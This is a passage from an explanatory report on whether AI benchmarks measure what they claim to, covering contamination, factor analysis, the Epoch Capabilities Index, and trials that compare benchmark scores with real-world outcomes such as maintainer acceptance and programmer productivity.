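
A model's failure on a new test can also be misleading. *The Illusion of Thinking*, published by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple in June 2025, tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer. It used puzzles that could be made larger, partly to avoid the contamination that affects ordinary mathematics benchmarks. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Deveci and Ataman cite the paper among studies in which models struggle to generalise.

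One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. The models had to list every move.

Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the longest solutions exceeded the models' output limits, and that some models wrote that they were stopping for this reason. When he asked for a short program that would print the moves for the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, models wrote one successfully. He also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people must cross without breaking a rule about who may be left with whom, had no solution. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three, yet the scoring counted the models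 as having failed these puzzles.

The objection about river crossings is decisive, because no model could have passed those items. The objection about space explains only part of the Hanoi results. Models could write up to about 64,000 tokens (word fragments). At roughly ten tokens per move, a solution for 15 disks would need over 300,000, but models also failed at ten disks, where a solution would need only about 10,000. Lawsen's request for a program is also a flawed test, because the standard program for this puzzle is in many textbooks and a model could recall it.

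Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated both tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Models solved very large river-crossing puzzles once the researchers left out the impossible ones, but they still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks. This is a real weakness, though a narrower one than an inability to reason. Even if a model understands the method and has a 99.9% chance of getting each move right, it will complete all 1,023 moves of a ten-disk puzzle only about 36% of the time (0.999¹⁰²³).

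Before reporting that a model failed, an evaluator should confirm that every item has a solution, that a complete answer fits within the limits, and that the model attempted the task. Having people solve a sample of the items under the same rules would catch many of these faults.

### Private and regularly renewed tests

The simplest protection against leaks is to keep the items private. Zhang and colleagues initially withheld GSM1k, but promised to release it by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%. They had to send the problems to the companies that run commercial models in order to test those models. They thought the companies were unlikely to train on the problems, but kept some unused ones in reserve in case the companies did.

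Keeping a benchmark private makes it harder to check. FrontierMath's problems were mostly unpublished, and Epoch AI didn't correct or remove the faulty 42% until 2026. Some AI developers may also have access to a private test. Fodor notes that OpenAI helped fund FrontierMath and had at least some of the solutions, though it is unclear how it used them. A reader needs to know who could see the items as well as whether they were public.

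Scores can reveal information about a private test even if its items stay secret. Suppose a developer tests 100 versions of a model on the same 500 private items and keeps the version with the highest score. If every version can solve 80% of such items and their errors are unrelated, the best will score about 84% or 85% by luck. The organisation that runs the test can limit the number of attempts or keep a second private set for the final score.

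Renewing a benchmark regularly avoids some of these problems, but it is expensive. Zhang and colleagues had to commission almost twice as many school problems as the 1,205 they could use, and professional tasks cost far more to write. Templates are cheaper, but they mostly produce the same problems with different numbers and cover only a small part of the range of possible tasks. Each new edition may also be harder or easier than the last, so an evaluator has to run some of the same models on both editions before comparing scores between them.

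Another option is to use problems released after a model's training ended, such as those from a recent contest. Developers don't always publish enough about their training data for outsiders to check when it ends. When OpenAI reported o3's results on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, the problems were already public. OpenAI said that o3's training data ended before the problems were released and that a search had found no contamination. Fodor replies that nobody outside the company could verify this, and that knowledge of the problems could still have influenced OpenAI's choices while developing o3.

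## Comparing a benchmark with other benchmarks

A benchmark with fresh items, a correct answer key and no shortcuts may still measure something other than what its name suggests. If a "reasoning" test and a "knowledge" test rank models in the same order, the scores are no evidence that the tests measure two different abilities. Researchers find out what a benchmark has in common with others by running many models on many benchmarks and seeing which scores rise and fall together.

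### Separating the capability from the format

The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a method for this in 1959. A researcher measures several traits, each in several ways, and puts the correlations between all the tests in one table. This invented example has two capabilities and two formats.

| | Reasoning, multiple choice | Reasoning, written answers | Knowledge, multiple choice |
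|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, written answers | 0.62 | | |
| Knowledge, multiple choice | 0.78 | 0.48 | |
| Knowledge, written answers | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

The two reasoning tests correlate at 0.62, less than the 0.78 between the reasoning and knowledge tests that both use multiple choice. If the tests' names were accurate, the two reasoning tests should correlate more strongly with each other than either does with a knowledge test. The format therefore affects the rankings more than the difference between reasoning and knowledge does.

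The tests that share neither a capability nor a format correlate at about 0.49. Sharing a capability raises the correlation by about 0.12, and sharing a format raises it by about 0.27. Someone who ran only the two reasoning tests might take their correlation of 0.62 as good evidence that they measure the same thing.

Noise can also lower the correlation between two tests of the same capability. If one test correlates 0.90 with a rerun of itself and the other only 0.50, the highest correlation to expect between them is √(0.90 × 0.50), or 0.67, even if they measure exactly the same capability. A builder should therefore check the reliability of both tests before concluding from a low correlation that they measure different capabilities.

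### Fifty-six benchmarks and their labels

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied Campbell and Fiske's reasoning to 56 existing benchmarks, using 53 models from 31 families. They grouped the benchmarks by what their creators claim they measure, which gave four capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation) and seven safety properties, such as bias and the refusal of harmful requests. They excluded four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four on which formatting problems distorted the scores. For the other 48, they calculated rank correlations, which use each model's rank instead of its score.

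Except for summarisation, benchmarks labelled as testing the same capability often didn't form a distinct group. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks agreed about as well with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as with rankings on other reasoning benchmarks.

The researchers also looked at answers to individual items. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted whether withheld answers were correct, assuming either that each model has one ability for both benchmarks or that it has a separate ability for each. They measured accuracy by how often the method gave a higher probability of success to a correct answer than to a wrong one. Assuming separate abilities improved this figure by only 0.011 when one benchmark was about reasoning and the other about knowledge, and by 0.016 when both were about reasoning. The assumption therefore helped no more for benchmarks with different labels than for benchmarks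 with the same label.

The method can detect when two benchmarks measure different abilities. Some benchmarks measure over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so models that score well on harmful-request benchmarks tend to score badly on over-refusal benchmarks. For pairs with one benchmark of each kind, assuming separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.062.

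Safety benchmarks with the same label often correlated only weakly with each other, and some correlations were near zero or negative. Their creators may define a term such as "bias" differently, or the term may cover several unrelated things. Desai and colleagues don't treat the weak correlations as proof that the tests are badly built.

The scoring format mattered in these data too. Among the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, two benchmarks with the same format tended to agree more than two with the same label. A regression that estimated both effects at once gave 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared label. When the researchers classified formats only by whether a language model did the grading, the effect of the label disappeared. However, existing benchmarks don't cover every combination of capability and format, so the two effects are harder to separate than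 in the invented table.

The bias benchmark BBQ includes questions such as "Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong?" The correct answer is that the question can't be answered. A model that picks John may be prejudiced about men and women, or it may have failed to recognize that the text doesn't say. BBQ has a separate bias score, but companies more often report accuracy. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

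According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model. A better score could mean that the new model reads more carefully but is just as prejudiced. But "reasoning" may be too specific a name for what BBQ accuracy measures. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks are hard to tell apart in the same data, so the score may reflect whatever makes a model good at most tests. Desai and colleagues didn't remove that common element before comparing the labels, and they suggest doing so in future work.

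Their findings held when they analysed older and newer models separately. They included only tasks with one question and one response, so the results may not apply to benchmarks in which a model uses tools over many steps.

### Factor analysis and the general factor

Benchmarks often rank models in a broadly similar order. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common, so individual correlations are very uncertain.

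Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that could produce such a pattern. Suppose the correlation between tests A and B is 0.72, between A and C 0.63, and between B and C 0.56. One factor can explain all three correlations if its own correlations with the tests, called loadings, are 0.9 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.7 for C. If two tests have nothing in common except the factor, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

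A loading is a correlation, so squaring it gives the share of a test's variation that the factor accounts for. For test C, that is 0.7², or 49%. The other 51% is noise or something that only C measures. When nearly every test has a sizeable positive loading on the same factor, researchers call it a general factor. Charles Spearman described one in 1904, after noticing that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

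With more tests, one factor rarely fits perfectly, and the researcher has to decide how many to keep. A common method, parallel analysis, is to run the same calculation on random numbers and keep only the factors that account for more variation than those found in the random data. Other rules can lead to a different number of factors. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, notes that one earlier study of language models found three factors in 27 tasks, while another found eight in 44 benchmarks.

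In factor analysis, the researcher decides what to call each factor by looking at which tests have high loadings on it. The names "general intelligence" and "size of the model" might fit the same numbers equally well.

### Taking the size of the model into account

Ryan Kearns examined that ambiguity in his Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. He used the scores of many open models on 19 varied tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks had in common. Models with more parameters (the values set during training) tended to score higher on this factor, and Kearns concluded that it was largely a stand-in for model size.

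Larger models tend to score higher, and formulas called scaling laws describe this relationship. Kearns combined a scaling law with a factor model. In his version, an AI model's size helps determine several capabilities, and these capabilities and measurement error determine its scores. The scores follow an S-shaped curve as capability rises, because they can't fall below 0% or exceed 100%.

This gave three sizeable factors, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variation, instead of one dominant factor. A version with the S-shaped curve but no information about size gave almost the same split, so the change seems to come mostly from the curve. All three factors were still related to size.

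Kearns also tested whether his method could predict scores on a task left out of its capability estimates. He estimated each language model's capabilities from 18 of the 19 tasks, then used the lower 80% of scores on the remaining task to predict the top 20%. This resembles forecasting stronger models' scores from those of weaker ones. He compared his method with one by Ruan and colleagues, which summarises the scores without modelling measurement error, and with predictions from model size alone.

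The average squared error was 1.156 for Kearns's method, 1.473 for Ruan and colleagues' and 3.561 for model size alone. Kearns's method did better than Ruan and colleagues' on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference between their averages wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.637), and about 70% of that difference came from one task, putting events in chronological order. The thesis supports estimating capabilities from several tests as well as size, but gives little reason to prefer its method to Ruan and colleagues'.

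### Whether benchmarks of paid work measure something separate

Companies rarely publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu used release dates instead. He took a snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from July 2026 and selected 12 benchmarks. Four of them, including GDPval, test paid work or the use of tools, and Zhu calls these the economic benchmarks. Of the 421 entries that met his rules, many were the same model under different settings, and only 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks. He fixed his hypotheses and pass marks before the analysis.

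One factor again accounted for most of the variation, about as much as 9.5 of the 12 benchmarks contributed. In random data, the figure would be 1.8. The second factor accounted for less than it would in random data. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared.

Release date accounted for about half of the variation in that factor (R² = 0.505). Zhu then subtracted the score predicted by each model's release date and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, just short of the 15-point drop he had set as a pass mark. The 95% interval was wide, from a rise of about 5 points to a drop of about 33.

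After this correction, parallel analysis still showed only one factor. The economic benchmarks had no factor of their own, so by the usual structural test they don't measure anything distinct.

Zhu also left out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11, first using each model's average score and then using three factors. The average accounted for 77.1% of the variation in the missing scores and the factors for 80.8%. The improvement was small, but its 95% interval excluded zero. A model's average score therefore captures most of the differences between models on these benchmarks, but omits some information that helps predict their scores.

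This result depends on the statistical method. Zhu got it with linear methods, which predict from a weighted sum. The single average did better with tree learners, which repeatedly split the models into groups (for example, those above and below a certain score). The tree learners made larger errors overall, which is a reason to trust them less. But the plan hadn't specified which method would decide the question, and Zhu chose the linear one because it had the lowest error.

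Even the linear result doesn't show that paid work requires a separate ability. The three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, by slightly more on average than for the four economic ones. When Zhu left out one economic benchmark, the other three were still available to predict it. He acknowledges that leaving out all four would have been a stronger test.

Zhu recommends that the builder of a new benchmark run both tests. The structural test checks whether the benchmark forms a separate factor after correcting for release date, and the predictive test checks whether several factors predict its scores better than one average does. In his view, a benchmark that fails both tests measures only general progress. That conclusion is premature if no existing benchmark covers the same ability, because there may then be nothing to predict its scores from. Zhu acknowledges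 that the builder therefore also needs evidence from outside the set of benchmarks.

In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) asked whether a cheap test of an occupation's tasks can predict GDPval scores for that occupation. They had a language model play workers and write 50 prompts for each of 43 of GDPval's 44 occupations. Another model then graded the answers by comparing them with a reference model's. The prompts cost less than $1,000 to produce, while the researchers estimate that GDPval's tasks cost more than $500,000.

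Model rankings on Wan and colleagues' cheap tests had an average correlation of 0.67 with the GDPval rankings for the same occupations. In most cases, these tests predicted GDPval as well as or better than general capability benchmarks did. Seven of the nine comparisons were statistically significant.

This result is encouraging for someone who can't afford hundreds of expert-written tasks, but it comes from only ten models. With so few, a correlation of 0.67 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. Averaging over 43 occupations only partly reduces this uncertainty, because the same ten models appear in every one. The study also left out some of the most expensive models, so it provides little evidence on whether the cheap tests would rank the current leaders correctly.

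### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one factor accounts for most of the differences between models, a single scale can be useful. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is such a scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope α. The expected score is

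score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score about 73%, and one with a capability of 160 about 88%.

A computer chooses the values that bring the expected scores closest to the real ones. Not every model has to take every test. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. If an old model has scores only on easy benchmarks and a new one only on hard benchmarks, models that took both kinds connect them. These connections make it possible to follow progress over many years, even though the best models soon reach the top of any one benchmark.

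The units of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ and objects that modelling assumptions determine the size of the ECI's intervals. A rise from 130 to 140 therefore needn't be the same improvement as one from 140 to 150.

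To check that the index is meaningful, Ho and colleagues used it to predict METR's time horizons. They estimated the relationship from about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, where it accounted for 85% of the variation (on a logarithmic scale). The median for single benchmarks was 62%. This is good evidence that combining benchmarks reduces noise, but weaker evidence of a general ability, because the index and the time horizons both rise over time, and almost any two quantities that do so would correlate.

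Gaps between a model's expected and actual scores can show where it is unusual. Claude models did better than expected on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A buyer who needs help with code would learn more from the coding scores than from the ECI. Epoch AI warns that a specialised model may have a low ECI even if it is very capable in its field.

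The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding any new information. Their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, so the index is general only across the tests that researchers happen to have built.

### Broad ability or shared progress

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want them all, so developers collect data and train for each one, and newer models end up better at most of them.

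Correlations alone can't show which explanation is right, because scores would rise together under either one. Children's shoe sizes, for example, correlate with their reading ability because both increase with age. Epoch AI similarly points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations between benchmarks.

Correcting for release date helps only partly. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.80 with each other and each correlates at 0.70 with release date. After controlling for date, the correlation between them is (0.80 − 0.70²)/(1 − 0.70²), or about 0.61. The remaining correlation could reflect a broad ability or differences between companies, since a rich developer can improve its models at mathematics, coding and office work in the same month. The correction may also have removed real growth in a broad ability, so a smaller factor afterwards doesn't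 favour the contingent explanation.

Epoch AI found some evidence for that explanation in a second, much smaller pattern in its benchmark scores. Models that rank high on it are good at carrying out tasks with tools but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models, which fits Anthropic's reputation for concentrating on coding agents. The pattern suggests that training for one kind of work doesn't automatically improve the others. But it was only borderline significant, and Epoch doesn't consider it strong evidence.

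A better test would be an unusual benchmark that no developer had trained for. If scores on it rose with the general factor, that would be evidence for a broad ability. Epoch AI notes that outsiders can't easily tell what is unusual for a model, because they don't know what was in its training data. A developer could run a cleaner experiment by training two copies of a model identically, except for extra mathematics in one, and comparing them on tasks unrelated to mathematics.

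The evidence so far fits a mixture of the two explanations. Which one is closer to the truth matters most for tasks without a benchmark. If the general factor is a broad ability, a higher score is a reason to expect better work on those tasks too, but if it comes from many separate efforts, a model may improve on every published test and still be poor at a job nobody has trained it for.

### What correlations can't show about one model

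Even when two benchmarks correlate highly across models, a model's score on one leaves a lot of uncertainty about its score on the other. Suppose scores on a general index and on a bookkeeping test correlate at 0.90 across 100 models, and the bookkeeping scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. If we predict the bookkeeping scores from the index, the errors have a standard deviation of 15 × √(1 − 0.90²), or about 6.5 points. A model predicted to score 80% on bookkeeping could easily score 70% or 90%.

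That margin applies only to models similar to the 100. If a new model was trained unusually heavily on general tests and not at all on bookkeeping, the error for that model could be much larger, and the old correlation would not show this.

Correlations also don't reveal faults that all models share. Every model scored zero on GDPx's law tasks, so those scores don't vary and can't correlate with anything. Similarly, if no model asks a shop's owner about a missing payment, comparing models on more benchmarks won't expose the problem.

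A factor needn't correspond to anything inside a single model. Two models can score the same on the general factor even if one works through each problem and the other recalls similar problems.

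## Comparing scores with results outside the test

Two benchmarks can agree closely and both be poor guides to the work people want done. To find out whether they are, someone has to record how models perform on that work and check whether the higher-scoring ones do better. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that researchers rarely check benchmarks against the real outcomes they are supposed to represent. Predicting some benchmark scores from others is much easier, and *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) does this for 133 benchmarks, but such predictions don't show how models perform outside the tests.

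### Designing the study

The bookkeeping firm could test whether its benchmark predicts how well models keep real shops' books. It could give 40 models the same 30 shops' records, have each model prepare a month's accounts, and have accountants check the work.

The firm should choose the outcome and how to measure it before it sees any results. It could count the accountants' corrections, the hours they spend or the money involved. If it tries all three, it has a good chance of finding one that happens to agree with the benchmark.

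The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. In a trial at METR, Becker, Rush and colleagues found that programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). With the tools, they also wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected the work to take. Measuring productivity in lines of code would have shown a large gain.

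The firm should run the benchmark before it collects the outcomes, and record the model versions, harness and scoring rule. Otherwise it could keep adjusting the prompt or dropping items until the scores matched the outcomes. Registering the plan publicly lets others check that it hasn't done this. The accountants shouldn't know which model prepared which accounts.

The study also needs enough models. If scores and outcomes correlate at 0.60 across 20 models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.21 to 0.82. With 50 models it runs from 0.39 to 0.75. These intervals assume that the models are unrelated, but five sizes of the same model share most of their training data. Trials with human participants rarely include more than a few models, so they can measure how far those models' results fall short of their scores, but not how well the benchmark ranks models in general.

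A cheaper study would compare benchmark scores with results on unfamiliar tasks. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, 2026) defines predictive validity for AI agents as the correlation between their ranks on a benchmark's own tasks and their ranks on tasks from other settings. A benchmark that fails this check is unlikely to predict performance on real work, but even one that passes may not, because the tasks from other settings are usually tests too.

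### Noise

Noise lowers the correlation between a benchmark and an outcome, just as it does between two benchmarks. The expected correlation is

observed *r* = true *r* × √(benchmark reliability × outcome reliability).

Suppose the true correlation between bookkeeping ability and the quality of the accounts is 0.80. The benchmark has a reliability of 0.9, but the accountants often disagree, so the outcome has a reliability of only 0.6. The firm should then expect to observe a correlation of 0.80 × √(0.9 × 0.6), or about 0.59.

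The firm can estimate the outcome's reliability by having two accountants check the same books independently. It can correct for noise by dividing 0.59 by √(0.9 × 0.6), which gives 0.80 again. But the correction is only as accurate as the reliability estimates. If the outcome's reliability were really 0.8 rather than 0.6, the corrected correlation would be 0.69. The firm should therefore publish the uncorrected figure as well.

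### Similar models

A correlation also shrinks when a study includes only models of similar ability. If *u* is the spread (standard deviation) of ability among the models in the study, divided by the spread among all models, the correlation becomes

*r* × *u* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*² × *u*²).

Suppose the correlation is 0.80 across all models, but the firm tests only leading ones, whose spread is 40% as large. The formula gives a correlation of 0.32/0.68, or about 0.47, for them. It is lower because these models differ less in bookkeeping ability, while everything else that affects the accounts varies as much as before.

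Noise also lowers the observed correlation more in such a group. If the random errors stay the same size while the real differences shrink, the two reliabilities fall from 0.9 and 0.6 to about 0.59 and 0.41. The firm would then observe a correlation of only about 0.23. With ten models, it could easily find no relation and wrongly conclude that the benchmark is worthless.

The lower correlation among leading models matters to a buyer choosing between this month's best models, because it indicates how well the benchmark separates them. The correlation across all models is more useful for studying progress over several years, though general progress over those years inflates it. It makes sense to report both.

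### Whether the benchmark adds anything

Even if a specialised benchmark predicts an outcome well, a buyer can skip it when a general capability score, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, predicts that outcome just as well.

Suppose the general index correlates 0.75 with the quality of the accounts, the bookkeeping benchmark correlates 0.70 with it, and the two scores correlate 0.90 with each other. The share of the variation in quality that both scores account for together is

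*R*² = (*r*₁² + *r*₂² − 2*r*₁*r*₂*r*₁₂)/(1 − *r*₁₂²),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the scores' correlations with the outcome, and *r*₁₂ is their correlation with each other. The index alone accounts for 56.3% of the variation, and adding the benchmark raises this to 56.6%. A correlation of 0.70 looks impressive, but here the benchmark adds almost nothing. If it correlated 0.80 with the outcome, the two scores together would account for 64.5%, which could justify the cost of running it.

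Adding a second score can never lower *R*² on the models used to fit the formula, so even a meaningless score may appear to help. The firm should fit the formula on some models and test it on others, preferably from different families, because a model is easier to predict when the formula was fitted to others in its family. On new models, *R*² can be negative, which means the predictions were worse than guessing the average every time.

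Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran this kind of analysis for commonsense benchmarks. They tested 23 open models on WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQA and Physical IQA, four well-known benchmarks with questions such as what a pronoun refers to or which continuation of an everyday scene is plausible. They then gave the same models eight tests with more context, on topics such as sarcasm, indirect requests and characters' false beliefs.

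Scores on the commonsense benchmarks correlated with scores on only a few of the eight tests. The correlations were strongest for False Beliefs, which concerns what characters believe, and TRIP, which concerns whether a series of physical events makes sense. Usually, no more than about one of the top three models on a commonsense benchmark was also in the top three on the test it was compared with, and a model's rank differed by six places on average between the two.

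The researchers then controlled for model size, model family and scores on three benchmarks of other abilities. None of the correlations remained significant. But 23 models are too few to control for so many variables at once, so this result doesn't show that the benchmarks add nothing.

The findings were more favourable when they fitted a formula to five model families and used it to predict results for the sixth. For accuracy on False Beliefs, predictions from model size and the three other benchmarks had an *R*² of about −0.28, while the best version with commonsense scores reached 0.48. For TRIP, *R*² rose from about 0.04 to 0.45. The commonsense benchmarks therefore contained extra information about these two tests. Predictions for sarcasm and for CEI, a test of social and emotional understanding, stayed worse than guessing the average.

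Gevers and Daelemans also tried revised versions of the four benchmarks, whose creators had removed faulty items or reworded them. None was reliably better than the original at predicting scores on the other tests. WinoGrande's rank correlation with False Beliefs was 0.88, but its paraphrased version's was only 0.35. Better items are still worth having, but a builder who claims they make a benchmark more useful has to test that claim.

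Noise may explain some of the weak results. CEI had only 31 items, so the score of a model that answers half of them correctly has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The outcomes were multiple-choice tests, scored by which option the model assigned the highest probability, so the study can't show how the models would behave in conversation. The models came from older families such as OPT, Pythia and Llama 3, and newer models far surpass them.

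### Whether maintainers would accept the code

A project's maintainers may still reject a correct fix that passes SWE-bench Verified's tests if it is hard to read or ignores the project's conventions. METR (2026) measured how often maintainers would accept the models' fixes.

Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes), 265 of which had passed the automated tests. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and covered 95 problems. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

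METR also had the maintainers review 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. To allow for this disagreement, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become 50%.

Even after this adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores (standard error 2.7). METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. The adjustment is uncertain because it depends on only 47 human patches. The 95% interval for the 68% figure runs from about 55% to 81%, so the adjusted rate of 50% in the example could be from 42% to 62%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty, but it is too small to account for the gap METR found.

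Some rejected patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were poorly written, which the tests can't detect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 of the 95 problems and Claude Opus 4 on 60, yet the maintainers accepted hardly any more of Opus 4's patches. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed almost the same number, 61 and 63, but GPT-5's code was of substantially lower quality.

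The models had one attempt and received no comments from the maintainers, whereas human programmers usually revise their patches after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better instructions would probably fix many of the problems. The gap also seemed to widen by about 10 points a year, but the evidence is weak. The trend was no longer significant when METR included only the models that were the best when released.

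### Whether AI tools make programmers faster

In the trial by Becker and colleagues, 16 programmers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects between February and June 2025. They had an average of five years' experience on those projects. Each task was randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

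Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had saved them 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% interval: 2% to 39%). Experts in economics and machine learning had also predicted large time savings. A study that relied on the programmers' own impressions would have reported a speedup instead of a slowdown.

METR notes that the leading models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. Such models still slowed programmers down in the trial, which measured something different from the benchmark. A model can fix half of a set of problems and still be of little help to people who already know the code very well. The projects in the trial averaged over a million lines and had strict standards. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes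 to its code. Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large time savings on small new projects.

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). The data covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten programmers who had taken part in the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the 47 new participants (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect.

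METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI would have saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged more people. Some participants ran several AI agents at once while doing other work, which made it hard to measure how long any one task took.

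METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models probably do speed programmers up. If so, the rise in coding scores since early 2025 correctly indicated the direction of change. But this single comparison covers two periods with different participants and tasks, so it can't show how much time a given rise in score would save.

### People using a model to answer questions

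Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, compared how models answer benchmark questions alone with how people answer them with a model's help. They took 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B each answered every question alone 50 times. The researchers then recruited 650 people online to answer the questions with one model's help. The participants could ask the model whatever they liked and earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

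For each question, the researchers compared how often the model was right on its own with how often people using it were right. The correlation was only about 0.45. If people using the model had been exactly as accurate as the model alone, noise would have lowered the correlation from 1 to between 0.88 and 0.94, so noise can explain very little of the gap.

This correlation is across questions, so it doesn't mean the benchmark ranked the models wrongly. GPT-4o did better than Llama both alone and with users, but its average lead shrank from 25 percentage points to less than 10 when people used the models. Users often left out part of the question, which hurt the stronger model, and sometimes caught mistakes, which the weaker one made more often.

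When the model was tested alone and could answer only with a letter, its accuracy differed from that of people using it by an average of 21 percentage points. The difference fell to 10 points when the model could reply freely, as in a chat. The more realistic format made the benchmark a better guide to how well people would do with the model, though still not a very good one. Both models are now well behind the leading ones.

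A randomised trial at the University of Oxford found a similar gap in medical decisions. Language models from 2024, working alone, identified the likely conditions in written scenarios far more often than members of the public did when using the models.

Other medical trials have had better results. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 medical students diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. Medical students may have benefited more than the public because they know which details matter and can judge whether a suggestion is plausible, but the trials also differed in their cases and other conditions. According to *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*,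 advanced models match or exceed trained doctors on kidney medicine exams, but there is limited and mixed evidence that they improve doctors' diagnoses in realistic settings.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Answering a question about a task is also easier than doing the task by hand. Language models do very well on biology benchmarks, and some researchers fear that they could help untrained people learn laboratory skills that can be misused. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether they do, with 153 novices over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of the time.

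Only 5.2% of the group with models completed the main series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The researchers had expected about 40% and 19%, respectively, and so few people succeeded that the trial couldn't rule out a moderate benefit. In an analysis planned after the results were in, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with models also tended to get further through the steps. The trial is fairly good evidence against a very large benefit from the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence about newer ones.

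### Why scores and outcomes differ

When a model scores well on a benchmark but results outside the test are poor, the model may lack the ability the benchmark was meant to measure. People and the model may also work badly together, or the outcome may require something that the benchmark doesn't test and the model doesn't provide. These causes call for different remedies. In the invented example of the bookkeeping firm, where the model scores 90% on the benchmark, the firm could tell the causes apart by comparing the work of the model alone, the work of shop owners using the model, and the finished accounts.

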